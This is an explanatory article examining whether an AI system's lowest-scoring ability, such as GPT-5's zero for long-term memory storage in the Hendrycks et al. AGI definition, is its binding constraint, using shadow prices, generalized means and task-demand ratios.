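# Weakest-link reasoning about uneven AI capabilities

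## Capability profiles and the zero for long-term memory

Weakest-link reasoning about artificial intelligence (AI) is the inference that an AI system's lowest-scoring ability is what holds it back. It starts from a capability profile, which lists a separate score for each of the system's abilities. The best-known profile is part of the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5's total score is 57%, on a scale where 100% represents the mental abilities of a well-educated adult.

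Researchers call such a profile "jagged", meaning that the AI system's strengths and weaknesses are uneven compared with the human pattern. The word goes back to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of highly skilled workers using generative AI. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, workers who used AI on tasks within its abilities performed up to 40% better than workers without it. On tasks outside those abilities, AI users' performance dropped by an average of 19 percentage points, and some of the wrong answers looked credible.

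In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner explains that AI capabilities are called jagged because, among tasks that seem about equally hard to people, some lie well within the limit of what AI can do and others lie beyond it. In her example, three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5) answered around half of a set of PhD-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search, yet struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice.

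### The ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities, to make "a well-educated adult" measurable. Psychologists built the theory over many decades with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who combined two older models into this one, co-authored the AGI definition. His version has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones and draws ten machine abilities from the rest.

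Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the AGI Score. They chose equal weights because they take no position on which abilities matter most, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They did not give fluid reasoning more weight, even though it strongly predicts people's results on other mental tests, because they argue that this correlation need not hold for machines.

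Within each ability, the points are divided among smaller tests, and a model usually earns them by reaching a set score. For instance, a model that gets more than 95% on a standard set of arithmetic word problems earns both of the points for arithmetic, provided that it did not memorise the answers. A pattern-completion test has two versions, one in words and one in pictures. On each version, a model earns no points below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points from there on. People do the grading by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different graders could arrive at somewhat different totals.

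They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | spelling, comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
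| Working memory | holding and changing information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent and accurate access to stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | quick performance of simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
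| AGI Score | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 scores zero on four abilities in this table. GPT-5 scores zero on only one of them, long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute most of the rise in the total to image support, audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). Khoja is also a co-author of the definition. A follow-up paper, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), cites GPT-5's total as 58%, one percentage point above the figure in the current version of the definition.

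Each of the ten scores is a total, and some of them combine quite uneven results. GPT-5 gets 4 of 10 points for working memory, with full marks for text, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound. Its 4 points for memory retrieval all come from fluency, the quick production of ideas and words. It scores 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements).

The number of zeros in a profile depends partly on how its makers divide up abilities. If accuracy of recall were a separate ability, GPT-5 would have a second zero. McGrew's older list instead treats storage and retrieval as a single broad ability, on which GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20, leaving no zeros in its profile. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

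### The memory tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define long-term memory storage as the ability to learn new information from recent experience and retain it stably. They divide its ten points among three kinds of memory.

Associative memory, worth 4 points, is the ability to link previously unrelated pieces of information. A sample question is "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" It also covers preferences and procedures. For example, a user might tell the system to put a comma before the last "and" in every list, and the grader checks a week later whether it still does without a reminder.

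Meaningful memory, worth 3 points, is memory for the gist of stories and events. For example, a user might say, "Please summarize the ending of my novel draft from yesterday." In a more formal test, the system reads a new 3,000-word short story and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives.

Verbatim memory accounts for the remaining 3 points and requires the system to reproduce information exactly, as in "Please recall the address I mentioned earlier today." Other items include a phone number, a limerick, a circuit diagram and a set of 10 to 20 words. For the word set, the system must recall at least 90% of the words and add almost none that were not in it.

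Most of these tests separate the learning from the question by "48 hours' worth of experiences", and some by a week. The question must also come in a new session, meaning a separate conversation, with outside tools such as web search switched off. The change of session is the main difficulty for a language model.

### Why a language model forgets between sessions

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The adjustments stop when training ends. Khoja and Hiscott describe the released models as "frozen", and Henning writes in *Continual Learning* that today's models cannot update their own weights after deployment.

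Only the contents of the context window change during a conversation. Suppose a user mentions her sister's address at the start of a chat and asks for it ten minutes later. The model can answer because the earlier message is still in the window, which holds the text it uses to produce its reply. The weights have not changed, so when she opens a new session the next day with a fresh window, the model no longer has the address.

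Henning points out that a model can also lose information during a session, when part of a conversation or set of documents no longer fits in the context window. He gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Software around the model can save pieces of text and copy them into a later window, but this doesn't change the weights either.

This explains how GPT-5 can get full marks for working memory in text and zero for long-term storage. The context window serves as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use storage to mean something closer to continual learning, where a system keeps learning from experience after deployment, in the strict sense by changing its weights. They suggest that a small add-on set of weights, which the system would keep adjusting as it works, might make this possible. Khoja and Hiscott think that ordinary research and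 engineering can probably close every other gap in the profile, but that this one needs a breakthrough, perhaps as big as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.

OpenAI acknowledged the gap when it launched GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model a significant step towards AGI but said it lacked many important things, including the ability to "continuously learn" after its release (*‘It’s missing something’*, the Guardian, 2025).

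### The jaggedness index

A total of 57% doesn't show how uneven the scores behind it are. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a separate jaggedness index to measure this. (This is Dan Altman, who works at Google DeepMind like the rest of the team.) The index measures how widely a model's scores spread when each is expressed relative to human performance on the same task.

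The calculation begins with the model's raw score x on a task, the average μ of a human group on that task, and the group's standard deviation σ, which is a measure of how far people typically lie from their average. The standardised score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

so a z of 2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the human average. Next comes clipping. Any z above a chosen limit C counts as C, and any z below −C counts as −C. With C = 3, a model that outdoes people by a factor of thousands on some narrow task still gets only a 3 there, and that one task cannot swamp the rest. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks:

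J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their average. J lies between 0 and C. A model that is equally far below people on every task gets a 0, and so does one that is equally far above them. People are uneven too, as Morris and colleagues note, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human group counts as smooth.

The two tasks in the worked example are AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden rule.

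| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tasks. It is also smoother, because it gained more on the puzzles, where the older model was weak, than on the mathematics.

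Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and the values depend heavily on the choice of human comparison group. They compare the mathematics scores with experts but the puzzle scores with people in general. If they had used people in general for both, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the ceiling of 3 in mathematics, and its index would have been about 2. The index for GPT-5 can't be calculated from the ten-ability table, because Hendrycks and colleagues award points for reaching set thresholds and do not give a human average and standard deviation for each ability. Even with those figures, J would measure only the spread of a model's scores, so a model weak at memory could have the same index as one weak at vision.

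### Profiles of later models

OpenAI and its competitors have released many models since August 2025, but no one appears to have published scores for any of them on the ten abilities. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later writing relies on the same two sets of scores. For example, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper about how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, uses the 2025 results to conclude that the systems tested fall short of a well-educated adult.

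Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also quotes the 57% for GPT-5, though it was written in 2026 about newer systems. Todd expects that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, files, instructions and repeated turns, but he doubts it would reach 100% on every ability. This is an informed guess, not a measurement, and it is about a model in a harness, whereas the memory tests are run with outside tools turned off. The published zero is for GPT-5 as it was in August 2025.

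## The argument from the lowest score to the binding constraint

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the path to AGI. They say a model that cannot keep learning has a kind of amnesia, which makes it less useful because it has to relearn the context in every interaction.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine. General intelligence is like horsepower, the ten abilities are like the parts, and a mind is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". They write that several parts of today's AI engine are badly defective, and that improving the other parts cannot make up for this. They also imagine a system with an AGI Score of 90%, which has full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage. They expect that amnesia would still severely limit what it could do.

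Khoja and Hiscott write that the whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", and they advise anyone judging how close AGI is to look at what models still do badly. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier" in 2023, makes a similar claim without the hedge. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog One Useful Thing, he writes that a system is "only as functional as its worst components". He is mainly concerned with automation, and argues that even a small weakness can stop a very capable AI from automating a task.

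The paper *Position* (2026) calls explicit memory (the storage and recall of facts and events) the cornerstone for AGI and urges researchers to prioritize building it into language models. Henning calls continual learning the missing piece of AGI and argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive until AI systems have this ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the AGI Score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. They have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A point gained in memory also raises the score exactly as much as a point gained in vision, so the case that memory is a bottleneck has to rest on something other than the score.

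### Four claims about a zero

Statements about weakest links often run together four different claims:

1. A system with a zero does not qualify as AGI.
2. The zero makes the system somewhat less useful.
3. The zero prevents the system from fully replacing a human worker.
4. The missing ability is the binding constraint, the one most worth improving.

Whether a zero rules out the label "AGI" depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, and a system with a zero can score at most 90%. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A score above 95% also requires some long-term memory.

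Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an equally weighted total hides a missing ability. He imagines an AI that earns 9 points for speed and none for memory storage, and he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses formulas in which a zero lowers the overall score more than it would in a plain average.

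Other definitions contain no memory test of this kind. As Todd explains, Google DeepMind's definition compares AI with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system is "competent AGI" if it beats the median skilled person and "expert AGI" if it beats 90% of them. Whether a system without long-term storage qualifies depends on the tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as AGI under a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, but concedes that the model's learning "dies with the run". We can't tell how useful Astra is from the fact that it meets one definition and might not meet another.

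A zero on memory almost certainly makes a system less useful, because a user who has to repeat her preferences in every session loses time. But almost any weakness makes a system less useful to someone, so this is no reason to put memory ahead of vision or accuracy.

Full replacement is more demanding, because a single indispensable task is enough to keep a person in the job. Mollick's argument is mostly about full replacement. But several gaps can each block replacement at the same time. Suppose a job requires someone to remember clients for years and inspect buildings in person. An AI system without memory or a body can't take over that job for either reason, so a developer who fixed only the memory would still replace nobody. A lack of memory can therefore block replacement even when memory is not the constraint most worth relaxing.

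### Binding constraints and shadow prices

The binding constraint is the limit whose slight relaxation would raise output most, with everything else unchanged. Economists measure the effect of relaxing a limit with a shadow price. Queen Mary University of London's *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes, defines it for a firm that makes several products from limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the extra profit that the firm could make with one more unit of it. If φ is the greatest profit the firm can make with amounts b₁, b₂ and so on of its materials, the shadow price of material i is

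λᵢ = ∂φ / ∂bᵢ

If the best plan leaves some of a material over, another unit adds nothing and the shadow price is zero.

A worked problem in Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) shows that the smallest limit can have a shadow price of zero. Its numbers could describe a workshop with three machines. Each door earns a profit of 3 and takes one hour on machine A and three on machine C. Each window earns 5 and takes two hours on machine B and two on machine C. Making two doors and six windows gives the highest profit, 36.

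| Machine | Hours available | Hours used in the best plan | Extra profit from one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 1.5 |
| C | 18 | 18 | 1 |

Machine A has by far the fewest hours, yet the owner would gain nothing from a fifth hour, because the best plan uses only two. An extra hour on machine B would raise the profit to 37.5, and an extra hour on machine C would raise it to 37. Both limits are binding in the textbook sense, since neither machine has time to spare, but machine B's limit holds the workshop back more.

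Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, warn against a similar mistake in development policy. An economy that performs badly usually has many distortions, such as taxes and weak property rights, and its government cannot remove them all at once. Hausmann and colleagues argue against simply starting with the largest distortion, because it may affect an activity that matters little for growth. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing if weak demand for investment, rather than a lack of savings, was holding the economy back. They recommend starting with the distortion whose reduction would bring the greatest direct benefit.

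They add that starting with the largest distortion requires a complete list, and some distortions go unnoticed until someone has a reason to look for them. Removing one distortion can also make another worse. If a tariff already leads a country to make too much of a finished product, lowering the tariff on its parts makes the product even more profitable. Similarly, improving the memory of an AI model that hallucinates could lead it to carry its false statements into later work.

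To apply this to a capability profile, let V be the value of the work that people get from an AI system, and let s₁ to s₁₀ be its ten scores. The weakest-link inference is that the ability with the lowest score also has the highest shadow price, ∂V/∂s. But a low score does not guarantee a high shadow price, because the score measures how much of an ability the system has now, not how much value a little more of it would add.

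There is some reason to expect the lowest score to mark the binding constraint. Many inputs have diminishing returns, so a little memory might add more to a system that has none than to one that has plenty. If returns diminished in the same way for every ability and a point meant the same thing on every scale, improving the lowest-scoring ability would bring the largest gain. However, the points in the AGI Score are a convention. A slight improvement in memory might also be worth very little until the system remembers reliably enough for users to depend on it.

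Khoja and Hiscott describe a case where a low score points to the wrong ability. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which the solver finds the pattern in a set of shapes. The models they discuss do worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given the same puzzles as written descriptions, the top models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models' ability to make out the images, rather than their reasoning, probably limited their scores.

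The ability with the highest shadow price is not always the best one to work on, because some abilities cost more to improve than others. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that managers can make bad decisions if they treat a shadow price as the most they should pay for another unit, since the profit figures used to calculate it may already include part of the cost. For AI, the difference in cost could be large. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that only memory storage needs a breakthrough, a developer might reasonably fix vision first, even if a one-point gain in memory would be worth more.

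### What the inference assumes

To get from a zero in memory storage to the conclusion that memory is the binding constraint, a reader needs five premises.

1. The score describes the system that people use. The memory tests exclude outside tools, but engineers build memory systems around language models, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The premise is false if the finished product, with its memory system switched on, does much better than the model alone. Reynolds regards such systems as a way to fake persistence. That matters if the question is whether to call the system AGI, but a customer might not mind.

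2. Valuable work demands the ability. A request to translate a letter usually comes with everything the model needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accepts that the context window is enough for short, self-contained tasks, but calls it a fundamental bottleneck for long ones. A text of 500,000 words takes up about 670,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, which is over five times what fits in GPT-4o's window. The premise is false if most of the work that people want from AI consists of tasks that need no memory of earlier sessions.

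3. Nothing else can do the ability's job at an acceptable cost. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they can create a brittle illusion of general ability. They argue that very long context windows are an inefficient and expensive substitute for memory, and that they fail on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. Khoja and Hiscott agree that this is impractical over weeks or months. Both texts assert this without giving measurements. The premise is false if some workaround does the job about as well at a price that buyers will pay, and they will pay more when the work is worth more.

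4. Nobody can rearrange the work so that it no longer needs the ability. An employer might have a person keep track of the clients and give the AI system a written brief for each piece of work. The premise is false if this costs less than it saves. It matters less for the claim about full replacement, because a drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could take over a remote job as it stands. The lack of memory could rule out a drop-in worker and still cost very little to a firm that is willing to reorganise.

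5. No other constraint is tighter. GPT-5's other weak points include hallucinations, which Mollick says still keep AI out of tasks that require complete accuracy. The tightest constraint may not be an ability at all. In one of his examples, AI finds promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to wait for clinical trials and approval. A profile of ten mental abilities has no row for the regulator. The premise is false if a comparable improvement in anything else would raise output more.

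If only the premise about tighter constraints fails, better memory would still add a good deal of value, though something else would add more. If any other premise fails, better memory may add little. The score of zero shows only that there is plenty of room for improvement.

### The pocket calculator

Shopkeepers and engineers bought pocket calculators because they were useful, yet a calculator would do very badly on the ten abilities. It cannot read, so it would fail the word problems that decide the 2% for arithmetic. It might earn the 1% for quick sums if the grader typed them in. A generous grader who awarded both would still give it an AGI Score of 3%, with zeros for eight of the ten abilities.

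Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this kind of definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

These cases refute the claim that a zero prevents a system from being valuable, as well as Mollick's sentence about the worst components if he meant it literally, since the calculator's worst components do nothing at all. The calculator works because adding up an invoice uses very few of the ten abilities, and the person using it supplies the rest by reading the invoice, deciding which numbers to add and remembering what the total is for. The language models of 2023 helped the skilled workers in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study in much the same way, even though GPT-4 scores zero on four abilities.

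A missing ability could still be the binding constraint. That depends on how much more valuable the system would become with a little more of the ability, and even a product that already earns billions can be constrained in this way. An iPhone, for example, might be held back by its battery.

The calculator probably has a binding constraint too. A faster processor would not save the shopkeeper a noticeable amount of time, because she spends most of it typing. A camera that read the numbers off the invoice might save her a lot. That would improve visual processing, one of the eight abilities on which the calculator scores zero, so the right ability to improve is sometimes one with a zero score. But the calculator also scores zero on auditory processing, which would not help her add up an invoice. Because the two scores are the same, we have to look at her work to tell which one matters.

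## How ability scores combine into an overall measure

An overall measure combines the ten scores of a capability profile into one number, and the formula determines how much a score of zero matters. The AGI Score is a plain average, so a model with no memory can offset the lost points with higher scores in other abilities. Compensability is the degree to which strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, objects to it in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that a system that fails completely at memory or perception is not general, whatever its average, and he proposes a measure in which weak abilities count for more.

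### The generalized mean

Fourati starts from a family of averages called generalized means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

M = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

The power mean raises each of the n scores to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, it is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 from either side, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

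*ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, illustrates the difference with a model that scores 90, 90 and 30. It prints the harmonic mean of these scores as 50.6, but the formula gives 54. The other values in this table are also arithmetic, except for the average:

| Exponent p | Name | Mean of 90, 90 and 30 | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average | 70 | infinite |
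| 0.5 | | 66 | 2 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 62 | 1 |
| −0.5 | | 58 | 0.67 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 54 | 0.5 |
| minus infinity | minimum | 30 | 0 |

The last column comes from economics. Economists use the same formula to describe production, with inputs such as labour and machinery in place of the scores. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-cutting producer would change the ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%. For a generalized mean it is

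σ = 1 / (1 − p)

Infinite elasticity means the inputs are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same petrol, and zero elasticity means they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

Suppose a model scores 90 for general knowledge and 30 for memory storage, and then loses one point of memory. With p = 1, one extra point of knowledge makes up for the loss. With p = 0 it takes about three points, and with p = −1 about nine. If only the minimum counts, no amount of knowledge is enough.

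### GPT-5's fall from 58 to 24

Fourati does not settle on one value of p. He calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the area under the curve (AUC), divided by the width of the range:

AUC = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

He leaves out lower values of p because the minimum is a poor measure of progress. It doesn't change no matter how much the other nine abilities improve.

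A single score of zero would make every mean with p at or below 0 equal zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with 0.000001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The middle columns of the next table show his results. His average for GPT-5 is 58 because he uses 5 points for working memory, whereas the current version of the definition has 4. The two columns on the right are calculated from the current scores, first with memory storage at 0 and then with it at 30.

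| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, current scores | The same, with memory at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 | 57 | 60 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 | 15 | 54 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| AUC | 7 | 24 | 23 | 54 |

GPT-5's score falls by more than half when the AUC replaces the average, and GPT-4's falls by about three quarters. The negative half of the exponent range adds less than one point to GPT-5's AUC of 23, because a single zero score flattens the curve there. Raising the memory score to 30 adds only three points to the average but more than doubles the AUC.

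Fourati runs the same thought experiment with a hypothetical successor that he labels "GPT-6?". He concludes from the large gain that the parts of general intelligence cannot compensate for one another. But the gain comes from the formula, which contains no information about what any ability is for. The gain would be exactly the same if the model had a zero for hearing instead of memory and the other nine scores were unchanged, or if the ten scores measured skill at hobbies.

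The measure can also rank systems in a surprising order. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system with perfect scores for everything except memory storage. Its average is 90, but its AUC works out to about 38. If GPT-5 scored 30 for memory storage, its AUC would be 54, so it would rank well above that system despite being no better at anything else. The lower-ranked system would probably be more useful to anyone who wants a film edited or a contract checked.

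### The number in place of zero

The size of the tiny number has a large effect. These values, which are also arithmetic, show the geometric mean of GPT-5's current scores with different replacements for the zero:

| Number in place of zero, in percentage points | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 (Fourati's choice) | 15 |
| 1 | 39 |

With ten equally weighted scores, a tenfold rise in any one of them raises the geometric mean by 26%. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, which no examiner could detect, raises it by the same proportion as a rise from 3 to 30. The AUC is less sensitive, but it still rises from 23 to about 36 when the replacement value is changed from 0.0001 to 1.

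Fourati says that the tiny number can stand for measurement noise or the lowest ability a test can detect. If so, 0.0001 is far too small, because the published scores for each ability come in steps of 10 percentage points, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to disagree. Using 1 instead would be easier to defend, although it would also be a guess.

How a profile divides up abilities matters just as much. If memory storage and retrieval count as one ability, as in McGrew's older list, and keep their combined weight, GPT-5's average stays at 57, but its geometric mean rises from 15 to 49.

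Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each ability, to the smaller tests that make it up. GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from 60 to 1.4, its score for vision from 40 to 1.1, and its score for reasoning from 70 to 19. He takes this as a sign that even 24 is too high. But GPT-5's auditory score falls because it has zeros for phonetics, rhythm and music, even though it has full marks for recognising speech. A company that wants transcripts of its meetings doesn't need the model to process rhythm, so for that company 1.4 is a much worse summary than 60.

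### Why the lowest score always comes first

To find out which ability the formula favours, we can work out how much the mean rises when one score rises slightly. Raising both sides of the definition to the power p gives

Mᵖ = (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ

Differentiating both sides with respect to one score s gives

p × M^(p−1) × ∂M/∂s = (1/n) × p × s^(p−1)

and so

∂M/∂s = (1/n) × (M/s)^(1−p)

The number of abilities n and the mean M are the same for all ten, so only s can make the gain differ between abilities. If p is 1, the gain is 1/n whichever ability improves. If p is below 1, a lower s means a higher gain.

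GPT-5 scores 30 for memory, 30 for speed and 90 for general knowledge. One more point in either memory or speed would raise its geometric mean by about 0.18 of a point, while one more point in general knowledge would raise it by 0.06.

If we treat M as the value of the system, ∂M/∂s is the marginal value of improving an ability. With equal weights and any p below 1, this marginal value is therefore highest for the lowest-scoring ability, whatever that ability is. The weakest-link inference was supposed to show this, but using the formula to show it is circular, because the result follows from the equal weights and the choice of p without any evidence about AI.

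When abilities have unequal weights, the gain from improving ability i is wᵢ × (M/sᵢ)^(1−p), where wᵢ is its weight. An important ability with a middling score can therefore yield a larger gain than an unimportant one with a low score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds suggests weights, only as an illustration, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14%, working memory 12%, memory storage 7% and speed 6%.

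These weights raise GPT-5's average from 57 to 64, which is odd because Reynolds complained that equal weights hide the missing memory. If memory storage then reached 30, working memory, with a score of 40, would have the highest return under the geometric mean. But at a true zero, memory storage would still come first under any positive weight, because its gain grows without limit as s approaches 0.

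The formula also requires a point to mean the same thing on every scale. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that putting two scores on a zero-to-one scale does not show that a rise of 0.05 is the same improvement in both. This is already a problem for a plain average. With a geometric mean, a rise from 30 to 60 also counts as a doubling of ability, but nothing in the memory tests shows that a model with 60 remembers twice as much as a model with 30.

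### Dividing scores by what a task demands

A formula that takes the work into account can give a different answer. Let dᵢ be the score that a task demands in ability i. For each ability that the task needs, divide the system's score by the demand, and then take the lowest ratio:

R = min (sᵢ / dᵢ)

Here R is a rough measure of how much of the task the system can do, with a maximum of 1. Abilities with a demand of zero do not count. Two invented jobs, with made-up demands, show how this works with GPT-5's scores. The first is judging damage to cars from single photographs, which never requires recalling an earlier case. The second is working as a caseworker with the same families for years.

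| Ability | GPT-5's score | Inspector's demand | Ratio | Caseworker's demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100 | 50 | 2 | 80 | 1.25 |
| General knowledge | 90 | 45 | 2 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Visual processing | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | none | 80 | 0 |
| Lowest ratio R | | | 0.5 | | 0 |

In the inspector's job, vision, with a score of 40, limits R, and memory, with a score of 0, does not matter. Raising vision to 60 would lift R from 0.5 to 0.75, but raising memory to 30 would not change it. In the caseworker's job, raising memory to 30 would lift R from 0 to 0.375, while raising vision would leave R at 0.

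If a job demanded the same level of all ten abilities, the ability with the lowest ratio of score to demand would be the one with the lowest score, and the weakest-link inference would be correct. The inference goes wrong when demands differ, and even the examples of interdependence that Hendrycks and colleagues give require only some of the ten abilities. Understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and solving a hard mathematics problem takes mathematical ability and on-the-spot reasoning.

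The ratio formula corrects the assumption that every task demands memory, but it has other faults. A memory score of zero gives R = 0 whether the job demands 80 points of memory or only 1. That is far too harsh for the 1-point job, where the system would only be a little annoying to work with. The formula also assumes that nothing can replace memory, when a notebook or a colleague could.

The average uncertainty users face also depends on which tasks they bring. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that is reliable at certain points in a space of tasks and less reliable in the gaps between them, with more uncertainty in wider gaps. A benchmark that counts every gap once understates this uncertainty because users' tasks fall in wide gaps more often, just as a person who arrives at a bus stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between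 buses. If the reliable points are randomly placed, the average uncertainty (measured as a variance) is twice as high for users as on the benchmark. The paper recommends weighting each domain by how often users need it.

### The match with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with scores on other tests. He reports that on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored about 10% at a high reasoning setting and GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. Both scores are much closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24 than to its average of 58. He adds that GPT-4's score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, is close to its AUC of 7.

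This evidence is weak because it consists of two models, each compared with a different test, and models' scores vary widely between tests. Fourati's appendix lists 17 benchmark scores for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, ranging from 1% on a set of hard contest problems to 94% on AIME 2025. With scores this spread out, it is easy to find a benchmark close to almost any number. For example, GPT-5.1's 61.6% on a test of long texts would have supported the plain average.

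There is also no obvious reason for the two numbers to agree. GPT-5's AUC is low mainly because it scored zero on memory storage; with a score of 30 there, its AUC would be 54. But the puzzles don't require a solver to remember anything from earlier sessions, so GPT-5 must have failed at them for other reasons, such as weak vision or weak reasoning.

Later models have done much better. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model it had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

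| Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | about 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro (2025) | about 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 90.4% |

Some of the rise could come from leaked puzzles. Opus 5 got its 90.4% on the 120 puzzles in the semi-private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that these puzzles carry some risk of leakage because they have passed through commercial AI companies' systems.

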